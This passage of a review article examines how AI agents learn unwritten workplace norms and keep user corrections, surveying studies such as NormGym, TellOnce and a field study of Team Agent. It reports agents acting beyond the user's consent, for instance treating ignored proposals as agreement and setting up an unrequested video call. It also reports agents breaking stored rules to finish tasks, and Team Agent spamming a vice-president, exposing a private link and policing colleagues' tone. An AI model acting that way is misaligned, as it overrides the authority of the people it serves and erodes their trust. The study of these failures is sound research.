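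Instruction files may also be more valuable inside companies. Bakal, who works at Yahoo, points out that models have learned the conventions of open-source software from public code, but a company's procedures, like the finance team's rules, are private. Yahoo gave its agents 87 packages of such knowledge, and 67 engineers surveyed reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. This is weak evidence about the size of the benefit, because the engineers estimated their own savings and Bakal designed the system.

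### Whether maintainers accept agents' code

A maintainer's decision on a change is a broader test of whether it follows the project's norms, including those nobody listed in advance. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but couldn't easily be used as written, because it lacked adequate tests, had formatting problems or was of poor general quality.

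METR's own staff made those judgements. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects. They reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems that scores agents with automatic tests. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or an agent had written a change.

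The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests.

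The maintainers gave these main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was wordy or didn't follow the project's standards.
- The change broke other parts of the software.
- The change didn't solve the original problem, despite passing the tests.

Claude Opus 4 produced fewer changes that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but more that failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models. Only some of these quality problems violate norms specific to a project, since wordy code would be unwelcome almost anywhere.

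METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects better instructions to solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current agents may do better. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which many projects require.

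The 68% figure also suggests a limit on what an agent could learn from files. If maintainers reject a third of the changes that their own projects once accepted, some of their standards must depend on the reviewer or change over time. Some norms may be visible only in how people react to a particular change.

### Differences between projects

Agents' results also depend heavily on which project receives the work. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long pull requests from five coding agents waited before someone merged or closed them. In Russo's illustration, one project takes 1, 2 and 4 hours over three pull requests and another takes 20, 40 and 80, so most of the variation is between projects. In the real data, from 392 projects, about two-fifths of the variation was between projects, even after accounting for the agent, the size of the change and other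 visible differences.

Projects also differed more in how they handled pull requests from agents than from people. In 280 projects that received both, the variance between projects in waiting time was 1.76 times as large for agents. At a project one standard deviation slower than average, agents typically waited about 2.8 times as long as at an average project, and people about 2.2 times as long. Rejection rates also varied more between projects for agents than for people.

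Unstated norms could explain this. Regular contributors know what each project expects, while an agent that works the same way everywhere will suit some projects better than others. Russo's data can't confirm this explanation, because most projects received pull requests from only one kind of agent, so part of the difference may come from the agents. Pull request size also varied more between projects for agents than for people, and an agent determines the size before any maintainer sees the change.

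Only 7 of 316 projects had a stated policy on contributions from agents in force when an agent submitted work, although more than half had an instruction file. These data end in July 2025, and more projects may have adopted a policy since.

A merged pull request doesn't always show that the agent followed the project's norms, either. In Russo's data, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. Some of those changes may also have lacked a changelog entry without anyone telling the agent.

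## Learning unwritten norms by observation and sanction

When an assistant can't infer an unwritten norm from files, it has to learn the norm as a new employee would. A newcomer to the finance team would notice that her colleagues copy the controller on their emails, or leave the controller off one of her own and get a sharp reply.

### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and her colleagues call this ability normative competence. As Li and colleagues summarise the definition in their work on NormGym, an agent must detect a sanction, attribute it to the behaviour that caused it, and adjust both what it does and what it objects to in others. Wynn and colleagues add in *Reading the Room* that the agent must do this from interaction alone, without relying on norms it knows from training. Hadfield co-wrote both studies, so they share one view of what a norm is.

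The office assistant could fail at any of these steps. It might mistake the controller's sharp reply for her usual manner, wrongly attribute it to the provisional figure, or understand that she wanted a copy and still leave her off the next email.

Both studies use arbitrary norms, such as leaving a café only by the left door or starting every message with the invented word "gramblix". A model that follows such a rule must have learned it from the group. A test that used the controller rule would prove little, because a model has probably read about many companies where the controller gets a copy of such emails. Arbitrary norms are also common in real life. Dress codes and greetings have little effect on anyone's welfare, yet people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

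These tests are probably harder than work in an ordinary office in one respect. An assistant that knows what a controller does could guess that she wants to see the figures, but general knowledge doesn't help with "gramblix".

### NormGym's hidden rules

NormGym simulates a café, a bank and eight other public places as grids. Each turn, each of the six to ten agents moves one cell or waits. The model being tested controls one agent, the newcomer, and simple programs control the rest. The newcomer has two goals in a fixed order, such as taking a seat and then leaving. It can break the community's norm, but when any agent does so, a red cross visible to everyone appears on that agent for one turn.

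The 50 norms belong to four families:

| Family | Norms | What the norm depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent goes | Everyone must leave by the left door |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent acts | Nobody may move on turns divisible by three |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the others stand | The queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | Who gets a shared resource | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

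The newcomer first spends 200 turns in the café. Each turn, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. At least one other agent doesn't know the norm either, so the newcomer has violations to watch. Li and colleagues then keep the model's last guess unchanged and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. In each test episode, the shortest route breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply by luck.

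The main measure, joint success, is the share of test episodes in which the newcomer reached both goals without a single violation. Counting violations alone would favour an agent that does nothing. Li and colleagues also trained a simple program from scratch by reinforcement learning. It reached every goal in the café when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With penalties, it reached only 11% of its goals and spent over half its turns waiting. (Similarly, an assistant that never sends an email never forgets the controller.)

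The table shows percentages for the café, except in the last column.

| Newcomer | Goals reached | Joint success | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | Joint success, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3 | 44.0 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3 | 24.0 | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 16.7 |
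| Ministral-3-8B | 49.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7 | 90.7 | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 88.7 |
| Best human on each norm | 100 | 88.0 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88.0 |

Opus 5 nearly always reached its destination, but in many episodes it broke the norm on the way. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the rule, not following it. The leading models did almost as well in a new place, which suggests that they had learned a rule and not just a route through the café. The other three small models that Li and colleagues tested scored between 0 and 1.3% in the café.

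The 88.0% human figure doesn't show that an average person would do better than Opus 5, because it counts only the best performance on each norm. Li and colleagues reported it this way because they wanted to check that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people attempted two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If each person had a 40% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 87% of the time.

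### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 turns but hardly improved after that, even though the models kept breaking the norm and seeing red crosses. Li and colleagues found that guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had concluded by turn 40 that agents must keep at least a certain distance from anyone in a different-coloured shirt. By turn 96, it had seen other agents come closer than that 173 times without a single red cross. It kept its belief until one of its own moves drew a penalty.

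Since the community punishes every violation, one unpunished approach would have been enough to refute the belief. The model's instructions didn't guarantee this, so some caution would have been reasonable. But even if the group punished only one violation in ten, the chance of seeing 173 go unpunished would be 0.9^173, or about 1 in 80 million. A newcomer that obeys an imaginary rule can learn that breaking it is harmless only by noticing that other people break it freely.

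The average results are weaker evidence than this case. In 200 turns, the other agents make roughly 1,000 to 1,800 moves, nearly all of them compliant, and even an ideal learner would learn only a little from each one. The newcomer's own violations are more informative than the moves it sees others make, because they usually come from moves it believed to be safe.

The way the models received the evidence may also have contributed. The prompts described the newcomer's own violations in words, and its memory kept up to five of them after they dropped out of the ten-turn history. Other agents' violations appeared only as a small cross in a picture for one turn, so a model that overlooked the cross had no written record of it. Testing the models with every sanction described in text would show how much of the difference comes from reading pictures. The human participants saw the same pictures,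 and most said they had relied on watching others, either solely or along with their own mistakes.

Models also inferred too many rules. Opus 5 often ended with four or more, of which 43% were invented and another 29% repeated its task instructions. For one queueing norm, it described the shape of the queue correctly but added an exit route and several areas to avoid. It evidently still reached most of its goals, but such additions could be a nuisance in an office. For example, an assistant might correctly learn to copy the controller but also wrongly conclude that nobody emails a particular colleague on Fridays.

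### Training on norms

Li and colleagues tried to train this ability into Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that started with 0% joint success. They used 33 of the norms for training and held back 17 for testing. They trained the model separately for each family, so a model tested on an unfamiliar queue shape had practised on other queue shapes.

Of the four exercises compared, the model did best when it practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether another agent's moves broke the norm, reaching 13.7% joint success on the held-back norms (7 of 51 episodes). Choosing the norm from a list led to 3.9%, choosing moves alone led to 2.0%, and judging moves alone led to 0%.

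The model did learn the exercises: after the combined training, it judged other agents' moves correctly 84% of the time on norms it hadn't practised, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when it entered a community as a newcomer, its beliefs still barely changed in response to what others did. Learning to judge moves when asked apparently didn't lead the model to keep using others' moves as evidence without being prompted.

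The experiment used one small model and one run per exercise, so it is weak evidence about training in general. The model that only judged moves skipped a preliminary stage in which the others imitated successful runs, which may partly explain why it stayed at zero.

### A group that answers with silence

In *Reading the Room*, three agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them, both running GPT-5-nano, know the group's norm, and the newcomer, running Gemma-3 4B, doesn't. If the newcomer's last message followed the norm, the others share their reasoning, which improves its answers. Otherwise they reply "No response," and this lack of help is the only sign that the newcomer has broken the norm.

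The 48 norms concern how messages are written. One requires a tick symbol, another requires the word "true" exactly twice, and a third requires "drendal" in place of "and". The newcomer mostly observes during the first of 50 questions, then takes part more and more often.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten discussions, including messages that followed the norm. It largely failed to follow the norms, even when Claude Sonnet replaced the small model, and the accuracy of its answers stayed below 30%. The newcomer's instructions didn't mention that the group might have a norm. They told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, which may have encouraged it to argue better or ask more politely instead of looking for a missing symbol. NormGym's instructions did tell the model to infer the group's norm.

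The researchers then added a second step, in which another model edited the newcomer's message before it went out. They tried four versions:

1. The editor makes the message resemble the group's past messages.
2. The editor first states the rule that the group seems to follow, then applies it.
3. The editor also compares messages that got an answer with messages that didn't.
4. The editor estimates what each member believes the norm to be, then combines these estimates.

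All four helped, but unevenly. The first was the most reliable, with about 61% of messages following the norm, although it includes no stated rule. The choice of editing model mattered just as much. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5-nano. Norms that required inserting a symbol or a fixed phrase were the easiest, at 61%. Those that required an exact count reached only 17%, and some of those failures may come from miscounting rather than from not knowing the rule.

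### Copying what nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members habits unrelated to the norm. One member might add a star to every message, and another might use the invented word "velmish". Nobody punished the newcomer for leaving these out.

The better an editor followed the norm, the more of these habits it also copied, and many editors copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one group, the only rule was to include a lightning symbol, but the editor concluded that every message needed a lightning symbol, a star, "side" and "velmish". In another, the rule was to include a star, and the editor inferred only that messages must contain "velmish". Editors that paid attention to sanctions still copied the habits, though somewhat less.

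In principle, the newcomer could tell a habit from a norm by watching the two members. If one uses a star, the other doesn't, and they still answer each other, the star can't be compulsory. The newcomer could also experiment by copying only some of what the group does. Suppose the group's messages differ from its own in eight ways, one of which is the norm. The newcomer can adopt four of them and see whether anyone answers, which narrows the possibilities to four. Two more messages, each halving the possibilities, identify the norm. A newcomer that copies everything never learns which difference mattered, because it always gets an answer.

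Copying everything is still sensible when it takes no effort, and the first editor was effectively instructed to do so. To give copying a drawback, the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the members lengthy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Both the newcomer and the editor knew the limit. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every combination of editor and model, and with Gemma 4 31B both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the editors kept copying until too little room remained for the answer or the norm. They contrast this with research on children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a drawback for them.

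NormGym included a similar test, with a better result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still followed six of the norms perfectly, and Li and colleagues report that it never mistook the habit for the norm. But it did worse on the other two, which each forbade using a door. In one of these, the model took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

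Several differences could explain why the two studies reached such different conclusions:

| | NormGym's test | *Reading the Room* |
|---|---|---|
| Model that infers the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3 8B, GPT-5-nano or Gemma 4 31B |
| Sign of a breach | A red cross straight after the move | No useful reply to a whole message |
| Agents whose breaches others can see punished | Any | Only the newcomer |
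| Norms in the test | Eight that the model had already mastered | A range of easy and hard ones |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model, which alone might account for the result. The visibility of the sanctions probably matters too, because a red cross marks one move by one agent, while silence could be a reaction to anything in a message of up to 200 words. Starting with norms that the model had mastered also made success more likely. But NormGym's test was harder in one respect, because all the other agents shared the irrelevant habit and the newcomer couldn't rule it out by finding an agent without it. Running the same model under both kinds of sanction would separate these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

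The studies' findings also conflict less than they seem to. Opus 5 wrote down many invented rules in NormGym because it identified the rule but not its limits, which is a milder form of the same problem.

### Agents in real teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent in real offices, which have neither red crosses nor a fixed reply for rule-breakers. The agent, called Team Agent, joined the chats, documents and bug lists of over 20 teams at a large technology company for five months and could act without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. Team Agent's developers are among the authors, but they didn't take part in the interviews or the analysis.

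Some people found the agent very useful, and it handled a few simple conventions well. In a channel with 1,500 members, for example, it suggested that two people who were dominating the conversation move to a side thread. But it also broke many norms that nobody had thought to write down:

- It cited outdated notes as if they were current policy.
- It tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bug reports.
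- When someone asked a colleague about an unfinished poster, it posted the link to the whole team.
- It treated a lively debate as a conflict and offered to schedule a meeting.
- It added emoji reactions that colleagues could take to mean that somebody was dealing with a problem.

People sometimes objected openly. One engineering lead told the agent in a team channel to stop talking, and it replied privately that it would prefer such feedback in private. More often, participants described reactions that the agent would have had trouble noticing. One person began ignoring it. Others moved conversations about hiring, or anything they wanted to discuss freely, to chats the agent couldn't see. This is worse than silence for an agent that learns from sanctions, because the agent also loses conversations it could have learned from.

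An unanswered message is weak evidence that an assistant has done something wrong, even if the assistant notices it. Suppose a colleague answers 70% of an assistant's messages when nothing is wrong and 40% when it has annoyed her. If the assistant initially thinks there is a 10% chance that it has annoyed her, one unanswered message raises that to only 18%. Five in a row raise it to 78%, but the assistant still doesn't know what it did wrong and may have repeated it five times.

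Watching colleagues helps less than it does in NormGym, because people may hold an agent to different standards. One participant said that people will patiently explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful immediately. Several disliked emojis, jokes or praise from the agent, although their teammates exchange them all the time. An agent that behaved exactly like its colleagues could still break a norm, and it would learn this only from reactions to its own behaviour. The models learn mainly from their own violations, which is therefore less of a handicap here than NormGym suggests.

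It would be a serious handicap when norms change, however. Suppose the finance team gets a new controller who doesn't want the copies, and her colleagues gradually stop sending them. The assistant keeps copying her, and she deletes the emails without comment, so it gets no correction to learn from. The only sign of the change is that other people leave her off and nothing happens, and GPT-5.6 Sol ignored that kind of evidence 173 times. Neither experiment tested a norm that changed partway through.

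Team members may not agree on a norm. One participant trusted the agent more because it was sociable, while another, a manager, never wanted it to act human or offer praise. The same manager thought the agent could usefully point out a manager's bad behaviour in the chat if nobody else dared to, but others thought that feedback should come only from people. In NormGym, the community has one rule and every sanction supports it, whereas in a real team the same message from an agent might satisfy one person and annoy another.

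Hadfield's definition also includes knowing what to object to, and Team Agent tried to do this. It privately criticised the tone of a joke meant sarcastically. One participant said they felt they had to be positive all the time because otherwise the agent would complain. Misreading a norm did more damage here than if the agent had misjudged only its own behaviour, because it made other people more guarded.

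The interviews can't show how often any of this happened, since the researchers chose participants to get a range of opinions. Team Agent was unusually forward by design, and a quieter agent would presumably have broken fewer norms. The study also didn't test whether the agent's behaviour improved in response to people's reactions.

The experiments and interviews both suggest that teams should state their norms where they can. Being told the rule helped GPT-5.6 Sol far more than watching for 200 turns. When nobody thinks to state a norm, a team can at least keep mistakes harmless and object explicitly. One team treated Team Agent like a new hire, giving it low-stakes tasks inside the team's own chat and correcting it when it went wrong. It is less clear whether such corrections last. When one participant asked the agent to respond less often, it answered "Sure", but the participant had no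 idea where in its memory that instruction had gone.

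## Carrying a correction over to later tasks

Suppose the office worker reads a draft for Dana and tells her assistant, "Always copy the controller." The assistant adds the address, but the next email with figures may be a month away. To copy the controller again then, the assistant has to identify the remark as a correction, recognise that it should last, work out which emails it covers, store it, find it when the next such email comes up, and follow it. If each of these six steps succeeds 90% of the time, all six succeed only 53% of the time. The assistant also has to change or drop the rule when the team does.

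### Stored text and changed weights

The assistant can save the correction as text in a file or database, and the harness then copies it into the context of later sessions. A developer can instead train the model on the correction, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

A correction saved as text takes effect immediately, affects only the user or team it belongs to, and is easy to read and delete. But it works only if the harness retrieves it at the right moment and the model then follows it. Training the correction into the model removes the need for retrieval, but usually takes many examples, can change how the model handles other tasks, and leaves no text that the worker could find and delete. A developer also can't train one team's rule into a model shared by thousands of companies unless it keeps separate weights for that team.

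### From a remark to a rule

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, describe a program that stores corrections as text. It runs alongside coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and handles each user message as follows:

1. A language model reads the message alone and decides whether it might contain a reusable correction. In doubtful cases it goes on to the next step.
2. The model reads the recent conversation to find out what the message refers to. It has to support any requirement with the user's exact words.
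3. It decides whether the requirement should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" leaves no rule behind, while "in this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project.
4. It compares the requirement with the existing rules, then reuses, revises or replaces one of them, or adds a new one.

The program separates exceptions from lasting changes in the same way. If a user who once asked for concise answers writes "be detailed this time", the program keeps the old rule, but it changes the rule if the user writes "from now on, be more detailed".

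"Always copy the controller" is clearly meant to last, but its scope is harder to determine. Taken literally, it covers every email, even one about lunch. The worker meant only emails with figures but didn't say so, and TellOnce uses the surrounding conversation only to clarify her words, not to add requirements. It would probably store a rule that is too broad, or no rule if the scope was too unclear. Relying on the user's words helps prevent invented rules, but people often say something broader than they mean.

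Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions, made up of 24 behaviours each phrased in eight ways. The program rejected all 48 instructions that concerned a single task and set aside all 24 that did not make clear when they applied. Of the 120 lasting instructions, it accepted 113 and captured the full meaning of 105. Real corrections are probably harder to classify, because the researchers designed each phrasing to have one right answer.

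### Silence taken for agreement

Sometimes the assistant proposes the rule itself. Suppose it writes, "From now on I'll copy the controller on anything with figures," and the worker replies by asking when her next meeting is. She has neither accepted nor refused the proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can tell this kind of silence from agreement.

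The study uses 160 scenarios, each in five versions. In one scenario, an assistant offers to accept all future invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. In one version, the user makes this the default. In another, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. In the other three, the user agrees only for friends from painting class, agrees but later changes the arrangement, or never receives the offer. Months later in the simulated history, a colleague invites the user to birthday drinks. The assistant should accept without asking if the user made this the default, and ask first if the user ignored the offer.

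The researchers scored agents on pairs of cases and counted a pair only if the agent got both cases right. One kind of pair compares an accepted proposal with an ignored one. The other tests a limited acceptance, with one request inside the limit and one outside it. An agent that always acted or always asked would therefore score zero. The table shows the share of pairs that each of two agents got right, out of the four agents tested.

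| Memory | Accepted or ignored, Qwen3.8-Flash | Accepted or ignored, DeepSeek-Flash | Inside or outside the limit, Qwen3.8-Flash | Inside or outside the limit, DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 8% | 3% |
| Full conversation history | 14% | 7% | 30% | 43% |
| Mem0 | 13% | 7% | 23% | 23% |
| A-Mem | 9% | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| MemOS | 11% | 23% | 25% | 38% |
| LangMem | 23% | 19% | 32% | 27% |

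The other two agents, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, never scored above 10% on acceptance or 23% on limits. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the proposal or ask would get about 25% of the acceptance pairs right. All four agents did worse, apparently because they tended to do the same thing whether or not the user had agreed.

Memory systems sometimes record a preference that the user never expressed. In one case, the assistant suggested buying audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to her passport. LangMem recorded that she preferred author-narrated editions, and all four agents later followed this supposed preference without asking. When Hermes and OpenJarvis, two complete personal agents, kept a proposal that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time.

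Agents also applied agreements more broadly than the user had allowed. One user accepted a proposal to turn on video "for calls with Leah only". Even with the full history, three of the four agents set up a video call with the user's editor, Priya, without checking.

Remembering more does not solve this. When Chen and colleagues added the text of the assistant's proposals to Mem0's memories, Qwen3.8-Flash acted on 53% of the proposals the user had ignored, up from 26%. Adding labels that showed whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered the rate to 29%. The researchers also built a Grounding Layer, which records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and checks this record before consequential actions. With LangMem, the layer raised the share of acceptance pairs that Qwen3.8-Flash got right from 21% to 51% and cut its rate of unauthorised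 actions from 44% to 8%.

In WildChat, users implicitly accepted 41% of assistants' proposals and didn't take up another 24%. The agents responded to both in much the same way, so an assistant that insisted on explicit agreement might keep asking about things the user considers settled.

### The access–compliance gap

An agent may fail to follow a rule even when the rule is correct and the agent can see it. Zhou and colleagues use the term "access–compliance gap" for the difference between having a past correction available and acting on it.

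They measured it with two months of one person's work with coding agents. From 32 long transcripts they extracted 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction. They turned 19 cases into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had deleted its temporary files, and used the other 123 to build the memories. The tasks didn't mention the person's preferences. The table shows how often six models followed those preferences on average.

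| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit scopes, checked during execution | 70.1% |

Agents given all 29 rules still failed 45% of the checks. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules didn't help, so agents weren't just overlooking the right rule among the others. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it, while others treated the rules as less important than finishing the task. Mem0's lower score is probably also due to retrieval, because an agent can't follow a rule that isn't among the five memories it receives.

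The last row combines two changes, explicit scopes and a checker, so the diagnostic can't separate their effects. The percentages also come from 29 checks based on one person's habits and could be quite different for someone else.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gap. When agents had the full conversation history, 71% of their errors occurred in cases where the history showed clearly enough what the user had agreed to.

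### Turning rules into checks

TellOnce tries to prepare a check for each rule. A short program can check a word limit. For a rule that needs interpretation, such as preserving comments that explain a workaround, a language model compares the agent's work with a written description of what follows the rule and what breaks it. Before using a check, TellOnce has a model generate three to nine example cases, then label them in a separate call without access to the expected answers. The check must give the right result on every case. If no check passes but the rule is clear, TellOnce still gives the agent the rule as guidance.

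For the controller rule, a model would check the content and recipients of each email just before the assistant sends it. If the email contains figures and the controller isn't copied, TellOnce can block it and request a correction. The assistant can appeal the result, and TellOnce can request at most three revisions per user message. If there isn't enough evidence, the result is "unknown" and the assistant may continue.

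A check can prevent this mistake only if it runs before the email is sent. In the experiments, TellOnce could block actions, but its published plugins for Claude Code, Codex and Copilot CLI run their checks after a tool call or at the end of a reply, so they would report the missing copy only after the email had gone.

Many rules can't be checked reliably. In a separate test with 31 rules, 19 couldn't be judged from the available evidence, and TellOnce correctly prepared no check for any of them. It produced fully validated checks for 8 of the other 12.

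### Results on new tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process by having simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks. They then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. In ClawArena's scenarios, files change during the work, and in the MemoryArena tasks, agents plan group travel. The table shows the share of questions on which an agent broke at least one of the user's preferences, averaged over three simulated users. PGMem is a competing memory system.

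| Benchmark and model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 53.6% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
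| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 33.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with TellOnce as without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's task score on ClawArena, for example, was 78.5 with TellOnce and 77.8 without memory.

For most models, writing good rules helped more than checking the model's work. On ClawArena, the rules alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's violations by 44.5 percentage points, and the checks cut them by another 16.3. The exception there was Claude Haiku 4.5, which hardly benefited from the rules until TellOnce checked its work. On MemoryArena, the checks made little difference to any model.

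The results may somewhat overstate how well TellOnce works, because GPT-6 Luna both ran the checks and graded the final answers. The grader didn't have access to the stored rules or the check results, but an agent that revises its work until GPT-6 Luna finds no violation has an advantage when the same model does the grading.

Feedback about how to do a job well also carried over, though less strongly. After learning from 60 programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6 on its first attempt at 49 new ones, compared with 37.0 without memory. Once simulated users had given feedback on the new tasks, it scored 68.2 with memory and 62.8 without.

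Finding the right rule gets harder as rules accumulate. TellOnce selected 93% of the rules that applied to a task when its library held 47 rules, but 80% when it held 497. It had also recorded only 105 of 120 lasting instructions faithfully. If both rates hold in practice, the agent would receive about 82% of the corrections it needs with the small library and 70% with the large one, and it might not follow all of them.

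### Repeated corrections over many sessions

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) counted how often users have to repeat themselves. Each of 100 simulated users had three preferences about working with the agent, such as getting the key points at the end of an answer. The users solved 20 problems from each of five collections, one per session. A user made progress only when an answer was helpful and respected the preferences, and otherwise restated the preference. After each session, the agent updated its notes with what it had learned about the user.

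Without memory, users of Llama 3.3 70B had to enforce a preference 2.98 times per session and solved 41.8% of the problems. With the notes, they had to do so 1.96 times per session and solved 46.4%, and most of the drop in corrections came in the first five sessions. Mem0 did slightly worse than the notes, with 2.19 corrections per session and 43.3% of problems solved.

Memory therefore prevented only about one correction in three. Agents given the user's exact preferences from the start did about as well as those that had to learn them, and sometimes worse. This suggests that most of the remaining corrections were needed because the agents didn't follow preferences they already knew.

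Badly written notes can also do harm. Qwen2.5-7B solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without (35.2% against 36.2%). After the researchers trained it with rewards for reflections that included every preference the user had enforced and no invented ones, it solved 39.6%. This training changed the model's weights, but what the model learned about each user was still stored as text.

Mehri and colleagues also ran a study with 19 people, who adopted similar preferences and completed three sessions with each kind of agent. By the third session, the median conversation with memory took 6 turns for people who only did coding and 4 for those who switched between writing, maths and coding, compared with 10 and 8 without memory. Participants found the agents with memory more personal, but less so when the type of task changed. They also reported that learned preferences worked less well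 than ones they restated during the session. Each person spent about an hour and a half on the whole study, so it provides little evidence on whether a correction lasts for weeks.

### An intern's second day

Feedback on one task can also mislead an agent on the next. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company in which the agent is an intern. The agent gets several tasks, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting, but must find the manuals and instructions it needs by searching files or asking colleagues. GLM-5 did best, completing 45% of the tasks, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 35%.

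In a second experiment, agents did the same types of task on two simulated days, with different details each day. After the first day, they received comments on every step they had missed, such as asking HR who maintains the website. They wrote down lessons from these comments to use on the second day.

Their scores then fell slightly. GPT-4o completed 42% of the steps on the first day and 36% on the second, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 36% to 33%. Both improved a little on hard tasks but got worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues explain that an agent often failed at a different step on the second day, so the lesson didn't apply. On easy tasks the agents had made few mistakes to learn from, and the lessons they did have may have distracted them.

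On hard tasks, hints from a person raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, while several rounds of learning from its own experience added only 0.04. In one task, GPT-4o had to plan an advertising campaign within a budget. It scored 0.31 without help, 0.62 with the correct population data, 0.85 with a hint about the kind of optimisation problem, and 1.00 with both.

The comparison is uneven because the hints concerned the task at hand and revealed much of the solution. Both models in the learning experiment are old, and newer ones may produce better lessons. But the results show that a stored lesson can be accurate and still not help. For example, "Ask HR who maintains the website" is useful on the second day only if the agent again needs to know who maintains it.

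### Learning from edits

Users often correct a draft without comment. The worker may simply add the controller's address and press send. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study how to train a model on such edits. They describe three methods, which all use the request, the model's draft and the user's final version:

- **Imitation** trains the model to produce the final version.
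- **Comparison** treats the final version as better than the draft and uses direct preference optimization to make such improvements more likely.
- **Cost** uses the amount of editing as a penalty, so that the model learns to write drafts that need fewer changes.

The best method depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose each edit produces the ideal text with probability at least γ. Under the researchers' assumptions, the gap between edited texts and the ideal is at most 1 − γ times the gap for the original drafts. With γ = 0.8, a model that imitates the edits perfectly keeps at most 20% of the original gap. With γ = 0.1, it may keep up to 90%, because it also imitates the faults that users left in. Comparing drafts with edits depends less on thorough editing, because it uses only the direction of the change.

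Misra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. A simulated user with hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting and closing, enforced either all of them in each edit or only some. The table shows how much editing new drafts needed, measured as the number of changes divided by the length of the draft. They didn't test the cost method because it was too difficult to implement.

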